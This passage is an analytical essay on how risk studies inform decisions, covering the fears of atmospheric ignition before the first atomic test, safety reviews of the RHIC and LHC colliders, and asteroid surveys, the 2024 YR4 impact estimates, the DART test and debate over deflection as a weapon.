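Bostrom points out that a safety analysis may also contain a hidden flaw, which can matter more than the tiny probability the analysis produces. Suppose an analysis puts the risk at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such analyses is badly wrong, and in those cases the probability of catastrophe is 5%. The possibility of a flaw alone contributes a risk of 0.001 × 0.05, or one in 20,000, which is 50,000 times the published figure. The analysis may still be good enough to act on, but the directors should use the larger number.

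A test can prevent a catastrophe only if scientists finish it before the directors take an irreversible step. But waiting is also dangerous if the project would protect people from something else. The imperfect test removes 4 percentage points of risk when the directors heed every alarm. If they care only about preventing catastrophe, they should wait for it only if the delay adds less than 4 points of risk.

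A finding can prevent a catastrophe only if it reaches someone able to act on it. A laboratory that keeps its findings secret may leave the directors as ignorant as before, and a public that learns of the danger may have no power to stop the project. Rules may also set how much evidence is needed to stop it. A commenter on *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* suggested that society might be unable to stop AI progress until somebody has proved it dangerous, whereas people do stop activities that are definitely risky. Under such a rule, the imperfect test would prevent nothing, because an alarm raises the probability that the hazard is feasible from 10% to 47%, which is a good reason to cancel but is far from proof.

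In Good's theorem, the gain from a study is zero if every result leads to the same act. A foundation can check for this before paying for the study by asking the directors what they would do if it indicated that the hazard was feasible, and what they would do if it didn't. If they would go ahead either way, the study can't stop the project, although it might still persuade someone else to prepare for the consequences.

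## What safety studies changed before the first atomic test and at particle colliders

Arthur Compton, one of the physicists in charge of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly decided beforehand not to go ahead with the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million. The novelist Pearl Buck reported him as saying this in a 1959 magazine article. The calculations gave a slightly lower figure, and the first test took place in July 1945. If the story is true, the safety calculations could have prevented a catastrophe, because a bad result would have stopped the test. But the story is a recollection from 14 years later, and the number is hard to explain.

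### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested to a group of theorists in Berkeley that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough for its nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy released could heat the surrounding air and make more nitrogen fuse, spreading the reaction around the planet. The physicists also worried that hydrogen in the oceans might fuse too.

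Very hot gas radiates energy away, so such a reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the gas loses it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated in a Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, that the losses exceed the gains. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, calls their arguments convincing. The three concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, and that a reaction consuming the whole atmosphere was less likely still. They considered reactions in steam from the oceans even less dangerous.

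The safety margin in this argument is a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, not a probability. An engineer who calculates that a bridge can carry twice its heaviest load has not worked out how likely it is to collapse, because that depends mostly on what the calculation left out. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller admitted a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way, but they didn't put a number on it. They thought further work highly desirable because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

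Kent therefore can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced Compton's figure. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, a central figure in the wartime work on the problem, about it. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe thought a bomb couldn't plausibly produce the necessary conditions, so the analysis gave no basis for a probability.

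Kent still thinks Compton probably said what Buck reported, because the article made Compton look as if he had gambled with everyone's lives and, as far as Kent knows, he never corrected it. Bethe and Kent could both be right if Compton quoted a figure that nobody had calculated. But that would also undermine the story about the threshold, because the scientists would have had no calculated probability to compare with three in a million.

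Konopinski, Marvin and Teller's report is dated August 1946, a year after the test, so only earlier versions of the calculation could have influenced the decision. Those earlier versions gave good reason to move from taking Teller's idea seriously to thinking it almost certainly wrong. Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk on the evidence of the time, so the size of that risk depends on whether we use the evidence from 1942 or from 1945.

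If Compton's limit was real, it was high. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. He may have accepted this because he feared that Germany would build the bomb first. Buck's article is weak evidence that the project's leaders would have abandoned the weapon in the middle of a war if the figure had been four in a million. It is easier to believe that they would have stopped if the physicists had found that ignition was likely.

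### How cosmic rays test colliders

A particle collider accelerates particles to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would collide gold nuclei. Some people feared it could destroy the Earth, so the laboratory's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists to review the danger. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999), examined three possible disasters. The collider might create a black hole that swallowed the planet. If the vacuum we live in is not the most stable kind, the collider might disturb it and start a change that would spread through the universe at the speed of light. Finally, it might produce a *strangelet*.

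Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. Some physicists have speculated that strange matter, which would also contain a third kind, could be more stable than ordinary matter. A strangelet is a small lump of strange matter. If a strangelet had a negative charge, it would attract nearby nuclei, absorb them and grow, possibly until it had converted the whole Earth.

This could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) lasted long enough to be dangerous, a collider could make them, and their stable form were negatively charged. Busza and colleagues thought each of these unlikely. Strangelets are cold and dense, while the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like producing an ice cube in a furnace. In one model, which they thought erred towards overstating the danger, the probability of making a typical dangerous strangelet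 over RHIC's lifetime was about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

Such estimates could be wrong if the theory behind them is wrong, and physicists build colliders partly because they don't fully trust the theory. The review therefore also relied on the *cosmic-ray argument*. Cosmic rays are particles and nuclei that travel through space at enormous speeds and have been hitting planets and stars for billions of years. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) explains that these collisions resemble those in accelerators, so the Moon's survival is evidence that accelerators are safe. The Moon is useful here because it has no atmosphere to shield it and its rocks contain iron, which has a fairly heavy nucleus.

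Busza and colleagues estimated that iron nuclei from space have struck iron nuclei on the Moon about 10²⁸ times at the energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator. They thought that accelerator was more likely than RHIC to make strangelets. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. If the two kinds of collision were equally dangerous, a single dangerous strangelet at RHIC would imply roughly 10¹⁷ on the Moon.

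This comparison flatters the collider, because the collisions differ in two ways. Far fewer of those on the Moon reach RHIC's energy. And a cosmic ray strikes a stationary target, so anything it makes flies forward through the rock and may break up before it can start a runaway reaction. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet made there could be nearly still. Let *p* be the probability that one collision makes a dangerous strangelet slow enough to survive. With cautious assumptions about both differences, the calculation runs as follows:

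- iron collisions on the Moon at RHIC's energy should have made about 2 × 10²² × *p* strangelets
- if one in a million of those survives being slowed down, about 2 × 10¹⁶ × *p* remain
- RHIC should make about 2 × 10¹¹ × *p* over its lifetime.

Dividing the second number by the third gives 100,000 dangerous events on the Moon for each one at RHIC. These figures come from a revised version of the review. The first version gave 10,000, which the reviewers said still left "a comfortable margin of error".

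### What the Moon's survival rules out

Kent pointed out that the margin was not comfortable at all. Using the first version's figure, suppose that the probability of catastrophe at RHIC is *q*. The expected number of dangerous events on the Moon is then 10,000 × *q*. If these events happen independently, the chance that there has never been one is

chance that the Moon survives = e^(−10,000 × *q*),

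where e is about 2.718.

| Probability of catastrophe at RHIC | Expected dangerous events on the Moon | Chance that the Moon survives |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | About 10,000 | Effectively 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | Effectively 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

The Moon's survival therefore makes it very hard to believe that RHIC had even a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the Earth. But if the chance had been 1 in 10,000, the Moon would still have had more than a one-in-three chance of surviving. A test at the 5% significance level could rule out only probabilities above about 3 in 10,000.

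In a note added to his paper in 2015, Kent guesses why the reviewers overlooked this. If catastrophe at RHIC were nearly certain, the Moon's chance of surviving would be about e^(−10,000), and the reviewers may have thought this so small that dividing the danger by a few thousand would make no difference. But the division applies to the exponent, so it raises the chance of survival enormously.

An invented example shows how far the Moon could reasonably move someone's credence. Suppose a physicist is 90% sure that dangerous strangelets are impossible. She gives 5% credence to a world in which RHIC has a 1 in 100 chance of causing catastrophe, and 5% to a world in which the chance is 1 in 10,000. Her overall probability of catastrophe is

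(0.05 × 0.01) + (0.05 × 0.0001) = 0.000505, or about 1 in 2,000.

Now she takes the Moon's survival into account. Her credence in the first dangerous world falls practically to zero, but her credence in the second falls only from 5% to 2% (0.05 × 0.37, divided by a total of about 0.918). Her overall probability of catastrophe is now 0.02 × 0.0001, or about 1 in 500,000. This is 250 times lower than before, almost entirely because she has ruled out the more dangerous world.

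Whether 1 in 500,000 is low enough is a separate question. Kent multiplies the probability of disaster by the world's population, then about 6 billion. The least reassuring limit in the revised review, 1 in 100,000, allows up to 60,000 expected deaths. Kent argues that nobody would have approved RHIC if a radiation leak were certain to kill far fewer people than that. When *New Scientist* covered the dispute, the head of a panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called this calculation "absurd". But it requires only the fairly modest assumption that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing the expected number of people for certain.

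Kent stresses that the Moon gives only an upper limit on the risk, so the 60,000 deaths are a maximum. He also stresses that the true risk is zero if current theory is right. The physicist in the example would calculate about 12,000 expected deaths at 1 in 500,000, and someone more confident in the theory would calculate fewer. Kent recommends asking whether we would still run the experiment if the probability were as high as the limit allows. That is a good test of whether the evidence from the Moon is reassuring *on its own*, which is what he set out to examine, but the directors of a collider can reasonably use the theoretical evidence too.

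### Supernovas and white dwarfs

The calculation for the Moon also depends on assumptions about physics. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) covers the worst case, in which collisions make strangelets that are almost motionless relative to the centre of the collision. These would be nearly at rest in the laboratory at RHIC, but on the Moon they would move through the rock at high speed and almost certainly break up, so the Moon could have survived any number of them.

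To close this gap, Dar and colleagues looked at cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. If those collisions produced strangelets, some would be slow enough for a newly forming star to sweep them up. They would then convert the star into strange matter, and astronomers would see something like a supernova. Since supernovas are rare, Dar and colleagues concluded that the chance of RHIC quickly destroying the Earth during its ten-year life was at most 2 in 100 million.

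They added that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. This is another version of the mistake about the Moon. Over 500 million years, or 50 million decades, the limit of 2 in 100 million per decade allows for one expected catastrophe.

Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, played devil's advocate and looked for ways both arguments could fail. If only collisions between two very heavy nuclei make strangelets, iron on the Moon is a poor substitute for gold, and the Moon gives no useful limit. The argument from supernovas fails if strangelets last longer than a millionth of a second but less than about a million years, because they could then start a reaction on Earth but would decay in space before any star captured them. It also fails if strangelets become harmless by absorbing hydrogen, the main gas between the stars. Kent didn't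 think any of this was likely, but he argued that a limit of 1 in a million means little unless people are at least that confident in its assumptions.

In their revised review, Busza and colleagues conceded that under worst-case assumptions there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit". They called such assumptions contrived and still relied on theory, which they thought was sufficient by itself.

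CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started up in 2008, revived the worry about black holes. Most physicists expected that the LHC could not make any, and that any it did make would evaporate almost instantly, as Stephen Hawking had predicted. But nobody had observed this evaporation. The Moon was again an imperfect test, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that, without an electric charge to slow it down, it could pass straight through.

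Giddings and Mangano addressed this in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008) with several layers of argument. Black holes should decay. If the theory of their decay is wrong, they should probably keep their electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. If they neither decay nor keep their charge, they may grow so slowly that the Earth will reach the end of its natural life first. If they grow faster, they would also destroy white dwarfs, the remains of burnt-out stars, which are dense enough to stop a black hole that would fly through the Moon. Astronomers know of white dwarfs that have lasted for billions of years, far longer than they could have survived in that case.

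This argument is better than the original one about the Moon because it doesn't depend on a single assumption. Each layer rules out dangerous possibilities that the previous one left open. But Giddings and Mangano assigned no probability to disaster, and the argument could still contain a mistake.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the general formula behind the earlier example of a safety analysis with a hidden flaw. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

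P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A published risk of one in a billion is only P(X | A). Ord and colleagues also put the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand, but they suppose that catastrophe would then have a probability of one in a thousand instead of 5%. This gives

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001,

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. Even a proof that a catastrophe is impossible only sets P(X | A) to 0 and leaves the second term alone.

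To judge how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues separately consider errors in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, and in the calculation. One study they use estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in leading journals get. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill a patient, 1–2% of drug doses are given incorrectly. The argument about supernovas takes around 30 steps. If each step has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument is about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the argument was meant to rule out.

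In 1954, scientists from Los Alamos expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release 4–8 megatons of energy. It released 15, because their model had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers had the right general theory and knew that lives were at stake, but still missed a reaction. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had allowed for this sort of omission when they asked for further work on atmospheric ignition.

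The RHIC reviews also had a gap. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that our own planet's survival is weak evidence of safety. Even if cosmic rays destroyed nearly every planet, people could only find themselves on one of the few that survived. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument with evidence about when planets form, and put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year.

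The formula also limits how much a single study can reassure anyone. Suppose that if an argument is flawed, we should return to what we believed before reading it. An argument with a one in a thousand chance of being flawed can then lower the probability of catastrophe by a factor of a thousand at most. Someone who thought in 1942 that there was a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere would still have put it at 1 in 100,000 after one such argument, which is above Compton's reported limit. A second, equally reliable and independent argument could have lowered the figure to 1 in 100 million. But independence is hard to get. As Kent notes about RHIC, the evidence from the Moon depends on some of the same physics as the theoretical arguments, so a mistake in that physics could weaken both.

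The numbers put into the formula are guesses, so one could object that a made-up "one in a thousand" should not overrule a careful calculation. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what value to give P(X | not A), and the answer depends heavily on it. If the catastrophe would have only a one in a billion probability even without the argument, the total stays at one in a billion. The one in a million example therefore illustrates how the formula works but does not estimate the actual danger from a collider.

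The problem remains even though these estimates are guesses. Using the published figure unchanged assumes that the second term is zero, which is also a guess and a less plausible one. Ord and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate rises to about one in ten million (0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶).

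They also work backwards from the risk society might accept. If the limit for the LHC were 1,000 expected deaths, and its safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, would have to be below 0.15%. They want somebody to argue for a number that low instead of assuming it. I think that is fair, and one could probably do it for black holes, since a mistake in one paper would not remove the other reasons to think they decay.

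In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, Kent (2026) recalls that during the dispute colleagues resisted even the elementary point that a risk depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability. He thinks the arguments CERN's scientists used would meet much stronger opposition today. He also warns against taking his own side too far, because tiny probabilities of enormous disasters could then dominate every decision. This problem, which Price also recognised, is known as Pascal's mugging. Before expected deaths influence a decision, Kent wants a trustworthy *lower* limit on the probability, an upper limit on the impact, and a comparison with other hypotheses that have similar expected effects. The Moon's survival can't provide that lower limit, because it is compatible with a risk of zero.

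Errors are easy to make, and Kent made one in his own figures. Early versions of his 2003 paper gave the least reassuring limit for RHIC as 2 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. He corrected this in 2015 after a reader queried it, but the 2026 paper uses 2 in 100,000 again. The error doesn't affect his conclusion.

### Whether bad news would have stopped the colliders

Brookhaven's director commissioned a review before RHIC started, and the reviewers reported that they saw "no reason to delay", so delay was at least a possibility. But nobody had said what probability of catastrophe would justify a delay, and in the revised version of their review, Busza and colleagues declined to say what upper limit on that probability would be acceptable.

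There was no agreed limit on the acceptable risk of extinction, and the possible limits were so far apart that a laboratory could always find one its collider passed. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", which would accept a new risk of extinction if it was smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 1 in a billion a year. Kent started from British rules on nuclear waste, which wouldn't allow even a one in a million annual chance of killing about five people. Scaled up to the world's population, these rules imply a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, a million times stricter than the asteroid test. He suggests 10⁻²² if future generations count.

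After Kent criticised the RHIC review's comments about comfortable margins, the reviewers withdrew them. Kent understood that the American government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original. This suggests that the strength of the evidence from the Moon made little difference to the decision. It doesn't show that the laboratory would have ignored evidence of a real danger, since the reviewers had found no new danger and still thought the theory was enough to establish safety.

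The review's practical effect depends on what Brookhaven would have done without it. If the laboratory would have started RHIC anyway, the review changed only what people believed. If public pressure would otherwise have delayed or stopped the collider, the review allowed it to run, which slightly raised the probability of catastrophe in exchange for the scientific benefits.

Kent proposed that society should agree on acceptable limits before anyone plans a particular experiment, and that experts with no stake in it should take part in the debate. For RHIC, he thought that more theoretical work, perhaps with cautious preliminary experiments, could have greatly reduced the uncertainty. His 2000 paper also gives an example of a finding that would justify a precaution without stopping the experiment. Physicists had considered positively charged strangelets harmless because they repel nuclei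 on Earth. Kent noticed that the pressure inside the Sun might overcome this repulsion and let a strangelet start a runaway reaction there. The danger is remote, but scientists reuse detector parts and send spacecraft towards the Sun, so a laboratory that might have made such strangelets could keep its old equipment on the ground.

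## Evidence that a protective technology works, with asteroid defence as the test case

Physicists studied atmospheric ignition and strangelets to find out whether a danger was real. Similarly, before anyone builds a system to deflect asteroids, engineers may not know whether this protection can work.

Suppose a natural hazard has a 4% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. A proposed defence would cut this to 1%, but it is only 50% likely to be feasible. If people are going to attempt the defence anyway, and will succeed if success is possible, the overall probability of catastrophe is

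(0.50 × 1%) + (0.50 × 4%) = 2.5%.

A study that settles whether the defence is feasible will move this probability to 1% if it is feasible or 4% if it isn't. The two results are equally likely, so the average is still 2.5%. But if governments will pay for the defence only after somebody proves it feasible, the probability without a study is 4%, because nobody will build anything. In that case, a programme to look for the proof lowers the probability to 2.5%.

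| What people will do | No study | Study finds the defence feasible | Study finds it infeasible | Average with the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build it whenever it is feasible | 2.5% | 1% | 4% | 2.5% |
| Build it only after a proof | 4% | 1% | 4% | 2.5% |
| Never build it | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Most real cases fall between the first two rows. Suppose governments are 40% likely to build a feasible defence without a proof and 90% likely to build it with one. The proof programme then removes

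0.50 × 3 × (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.75 percentage points.

Good news about a defence reduces risk only if someone acts on it. If engineers show that an asteroid defence would work and everyone ignores them, the danger is as great as before. By contrast, if scientists show that a feared reaction is impossible, everyone is safe from it even if they ignore the finding. Someone has to act on news about a hazard only when the news is bad.

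### What asteroid surveys change

We can test this reasoning on asteroids, because astronomers have spent decades looking for dangerous ones and engineers have tried to move one. Before the big surveys, astronomers knew of about 100 Earth-crossing asteroids a kilometre or more across, and thought there were about 2,000 (Sagan and Ostro, 1994, *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*). Sagan and Ostro estimated that an object about 1.5 kilometres wide could end agriculture and kill more than a billion people, and that impacts on that scale happen roughly once in 500,000 years, which is a probability of about 1 in 5,000 per century. Extinction is less likely, since Bostrom thinks it would probably take an object 3–10 kilometres wide.

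Sagan and Ostro supported a proposed survey called Spaceguard, whose planners wanted to use six telescopes to find more than 95% of the kilometre-sized objects within 30 years, for $300 million. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 discovered asteroids larger than a kilometre and estimates that 50 remain to be found. By that count, astronomers have found about 95% of them. The estimated total has also fallen by more than half since 1994, so astronomers have learned about undiscovered asteroids as well as discovered ones.

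None of this work moved an asteroid. To see what it did to the estimated risk, suppose that the 1 in 5,000 is spread evenly over the 924 large asteroids, and that none of the 874 known ones will hit the Earth this century. The remaining probability is

(1/5,000) × (50/924) = about 1 in 92,000.

The figure is lower only because people can now rule out most of the ways an impact could have happened.

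The survey could also have found an asteroid that was going to hit. If nobody could have stopped such an asteroid, a perfect and complete survey in 1994 had a 4,999 in 5,000 chance of lowering the century's probability to 0 and a 1 in 5,000 chance of raising it to 1.

The figure of 1 in 92,000 understates the remaining risk, because a survey of asteroids doesn't cover comets. Long-period comets come from far beyond the planets, and we may detect them only a few months before impact. Sagan and Ostro thought that comets might make up as much as a quarter of the serious danger. If they make up a full quarter, the remaining probability is about 1 in 17,000, most of it from comets.

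Surveys are much less complete for smaller asteroids. NASA lists 11,373 known asteroids larger than 140 metres and estimates that about 14,000 more are undiscovered. An object of that size could wreck a city or a region but not end civilisation.

### The asteroid that might have hit in 2032

On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile found an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that had passed the Earth two days earlier. Astronomers soon saw that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025) reports that the estimated probability of impact passed 1% on 27 January. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) records a rise to 2.3% and then, on 18 February, to 3.1%, the highest probability NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. Within about a week, the estimate had fallen to practically zero.

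Asteroid 2024 YR4 was never an existential threat. It is about 60 metres wide, so a one-kilometre asteroid of the same density would have more than 4,000 times its mass. Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* compares the energy of a possible impact to that of several atomic bombs, enough to devastate a city. The case is useful because evidence about one unchanging fact arrived in public over a few weeks.

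The estimate rose before it fell because of the way astronomers calculate it. They work out the range of places where the asteroid could be on the day, given the observations so far, and ask how much of that range the Earth covers. Imagine that the possible positions form a line 1.3 million kilometres long, all equally likely, and that the Earth, which is about 13,000 kilometres wide, lies somewhere on it. The probability of impact is 1%. The next night's observations rule out a quarter of the line. There is a 75% chance that the Earth is in the part that remains, in which case the probability rises to 1.33%. There is a 25% chance that the Earth is in the part they have ruled out, and then the probability is 0. The average is still

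(0.75 × 1.33%) + (0.25 × 0) = 1%.

On any one night the estimate is more likely to rise than to fall, although it will most likely end at 0. After four such nights in a row without ruling out an impact, it would be 3.2%, close to the real peak. The chance of it dropping to 0 before then would have been 68%.

While the figure was still 3.1%, the biostatistician Lumley (2025) predicted in *Low-flying rocks* that it would most likely keep rising for a while and then suddenly drop to zero, though it might go to 100%.

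If such estimates are well calibrated, about 31 out of every 32 asteroids that reach a 3.1% probability of impact will miss. Farnocchia similarly calculates that, because objects of this size hit the Earth about once in 5,000 years, one with a 1% probability of impact should turn up about once in 50 years. A series of alarms followed by misses therefore wouldn't show that astronomers had exaggerated.

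The same observations that cleared the Earth made a collision with the Moon look more likely:

| When NASA gave the estimate | Probability of hitting the Earth in 2032 | Probability of hitting the Moon in 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February 2025 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| After observations on 19–20 February 2025 | 0.28% | 1% |
| Late February 2025 | 0.004% | 1.7% |
| Before the February 2026 observations | No significant risk | 4.3% |
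| March 2026 | No significant risk | Ruled out |

The European Space Agency's estimates for the same asteroid were slightly different. *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (ESA, 2025) reports that the probability of an Earth impact peaked at 2.8% and then fell to 0.001%. The agencies could agree on the orbit but differ on the probability, because each estimate depends on how the analysts weigh the observations.

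By the spring of 2025, the asteroid was too faint for telescopes on the ground, which were not expected to see it again until 2028. de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, used the James Webb Space Telescope to find it in February 2026. Before then, by their figures, its expected position at the time of the close approach was 269,000 kilometres away along a line through the Earth, with a standard deviation of 23,000. It would hit the Moon if it was between 257,870 and 260,500 kilometres away. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation gives about a 4% chance of falling in that range, which is the source of the earlier 4% estimate. The new observations put the asteroid at 280,610 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 720, so the nearest edge of the range is now about 28 standard deviations away.

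De Wit and colleagues also ruled out an impact on Earth for the next 100 years. NASA (2026) said the change reflected better precision "rather than a shift in its orbital path". The agency expects the asteroid to pass about 21,200 kilometres above the Moon's surface.

Asteroid 2024 YR4 is a very good example for the view that learning changes only credence. Small disturbances aside, it was always going to miss Earth, and the 3.1% impact probability described what astronomers knew. But governments in February 2025 didn't know it would miss, so 3.1% was the right figure for deciding whether to spend telescope time on it.

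### What DART did to an asteroid

In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART (Double Asteroid Redirection Test) into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one. The spacecraft hit at 14,000 miles an hour (The Washington Times, 2026). Each orbit had taken Dimorphos just under 12 hours. The collision changed that time by 32 minutes, according to a headline in FOX Weather's *Dangerous asteroid no longer expected to hit the moon in 2032*.

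A test like DART provides evidence that people can hit a small asteroid and change its motion, which was true before anyone tried. It also gives engineers experience that makes a later attempt more likely to succeed. The evidence helps only through later decisions, while the experience itself increases what people are able to do.

The test is much weaker evidence that we could deflect an asteroid large enough to threaten humanity. Dimorphos is roughly 160 metres wide. A one-kilometre asteroid of the same density has about 240 times its mass, so the same blow would change its speed by only 1/240 as much. For a ten-kilometre asteroid, the factor is about 240,000. Engineers could send heavier spacecraft, or many of them, but Sagan and Ostro expected large bodies to need nuclear explosions. In the plan they describe, engineers explode several or many bombs of up to 20 megatons each above the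 surface and track the asteroid after each one. They thought a single large explosion would be unwise because nobody knows exactly how strong the bomb or the asteroid is. Nobody has tested this method on an asteroid. Treaties of 1963 and 1967 forbid nuclear weapons in space, though Sagan and Ostro presumed governments would relax the rules to save civilisation.

A success like DART can raise confidence in a larger defence without settling whether it works. Suppose, for example, that the larger defence needs accurate guidance, which engineers think is 80% likely to be achievable, and a strong enough push, which they think is 60% likely. If the two are independent, the defence is 48% likely to be feasible. A test that proves the guidance is achievable raises this to 60%, but repeating that test can't raise it further because the push is still untested.

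Time matters as much as force. An asteroid heading for the centre of the Earth has to move about 6,400 kilometres, the Earth's radius, to miss. If we ignore the Earth's gravity and the curvature of the orbit, the necessary change in speed is that distance divided by the warning time:

- ten years before impact, about 2 centimetres a second
- one year before, about 20 centimetres a second
- two months before, about 1.2 metres a second.

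Sagan and Ostro warn that a single push that changes the asteroid's velocity by more than about 1 metre a second would break it apart. On these rough figures, an asteroid that people could deflect with ten years' warning may be impossible to deflect safely in one push with two months' warning. Earlier discovery can therefore make deflection feasible without altering the asteroid.

### Detection without a way to respond

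Suppose that astronomers find a share *d* of dangerous asteroids in time, and that engineers can deflect a share *f* of those they find. If the original probability is 1 in 5,000, the probability with both is

(1/5,000) × (1 − *d* × *f*).

If astronomers find 95% of hazardous asteroids but nobody can deflect any, the risk is still 1 in 5,000. With the same survey and deflection that works 80% of the time, it falls to about 1 in 21,000. A deflection system without a survey also leaves the risk at 1 in 5,000, since its operators wouldn't know where to send it. These probabilities are estimated before anyone knows what the survey will find.

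In February 2026, more than three years after DART, the Washington Times reported that space officials had no way to deflect the tens of thousands of city-threatening asteroids that remained untracked. NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, said the agency had located only about 40% of the asteroids larger than 140 metres. People now have good evidence that they can push a small asteroid, but nobody has yet built a defence ready for use.

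If 2024 YR4 had been on course to hit the Earth, people could have saved lives without deflecting it. Smithsonian Magazine's *Chance of asteroid strike in 2032 drops sharply after record setting rise* points out that authorities would have had time to plan evacuations. Astronomers knew the plane of the asteroid's orbit well enough to draw an arc across the Earth where it might land, and evacuation would have been practical once they had narrowed down the location. Nowhere would be safe from a ten-kilometre asteroid. Stored food and shelters might help some people survive, but otherwise detection would save lives only if it led to deflection.

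Detecting small asteroids early could also keep their impacts from being mistaken for attacks. In 1908, an asteroid exploded over Siberia and flattened about two thousand square kilometres of forest. The London Review of Books' *Paradoxes of planetary defence* suggests that if it had struck fifty years later, it might have set off a nuclear war. If so, astronomers could have prevented a far larger catastrophe just by announcing the impact in advance.

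### Whether the power to deflect is a danger

Sagan and Ostro wanted astronomers to survey asteroids, but they opposed building the means to deflect them before anyone had found a threat. They argued that anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth may be able to push another towards it. They admitted that this was harder, but not by orders of magnitude. For example, the asteroid 1991 OA would pass near enough in 2070 that nuclear explosions totalling only about 60 megatons could send it into the Earth.

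An attacker has few such opportunities when astronomers know of few asteroids. Sagan and Ostro expected the 100 or so large ones known in 1994 to provide about one suitable object per century. If nearly all of the estimated 2,000 were catalogued, they thought an attacker might need only a few years to find one and redirect it. The survey that makes defence possible would therefore help an attacker too. Sagan and Ostro answered the objection that only a madman would do this by arguing that madmen sometimes govern modern states, citing Hitler's 1945 order to destroy Germany.

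Natural impacts large enough to cause a global catastrophe happen about once in 500,000 years. A deflection system that stopped all of them would still increase the danger if the annual probability of somebody using it to cause such an impact was greater than 1 in 500,000. Sagan and Ostro thought the probability of misuse was unknown but probably much higher than the natural risk. They also thought people would lose almost nothing by waiting to build one, because a survey should give decades of warning about a large asteroid, and the technology would be cheaper and safer by then.

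The most detailed reply is Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*. A defender can push an asteroid anywhere except towards the Earth, while an attacker has to hit one small target, so a system good enough for defence may be useless for attack. Asteroids also make poor weapons. They arrive months or years after the decision to use them, are hard to hide, can be used only once, and may destroy the attacker's own country. Other states could see one coming and push it away. Founders Pledge quotes analysts at RAND, a research organisation, who concluded that nuclear powers might find asteroid weapons "of only academic interest".

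Most of these points concern governments that want to win wars. They apply less to somebody who wants to kill everyone, as Founders Pledge acknowledges, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as a group with nearly that aim. It answers that such people would find biological weapons far cheaper and easier. That seems right for a small group, which could hardly run a space programme in secret, but it is less convincing for a ruler who already controls one. Sagan and Ostro also doubted that others would notice an attack in time, since the attacker might hide the explosions behind the asteroid. They asked who would pay to watch for bombs 300 million kilometres away.

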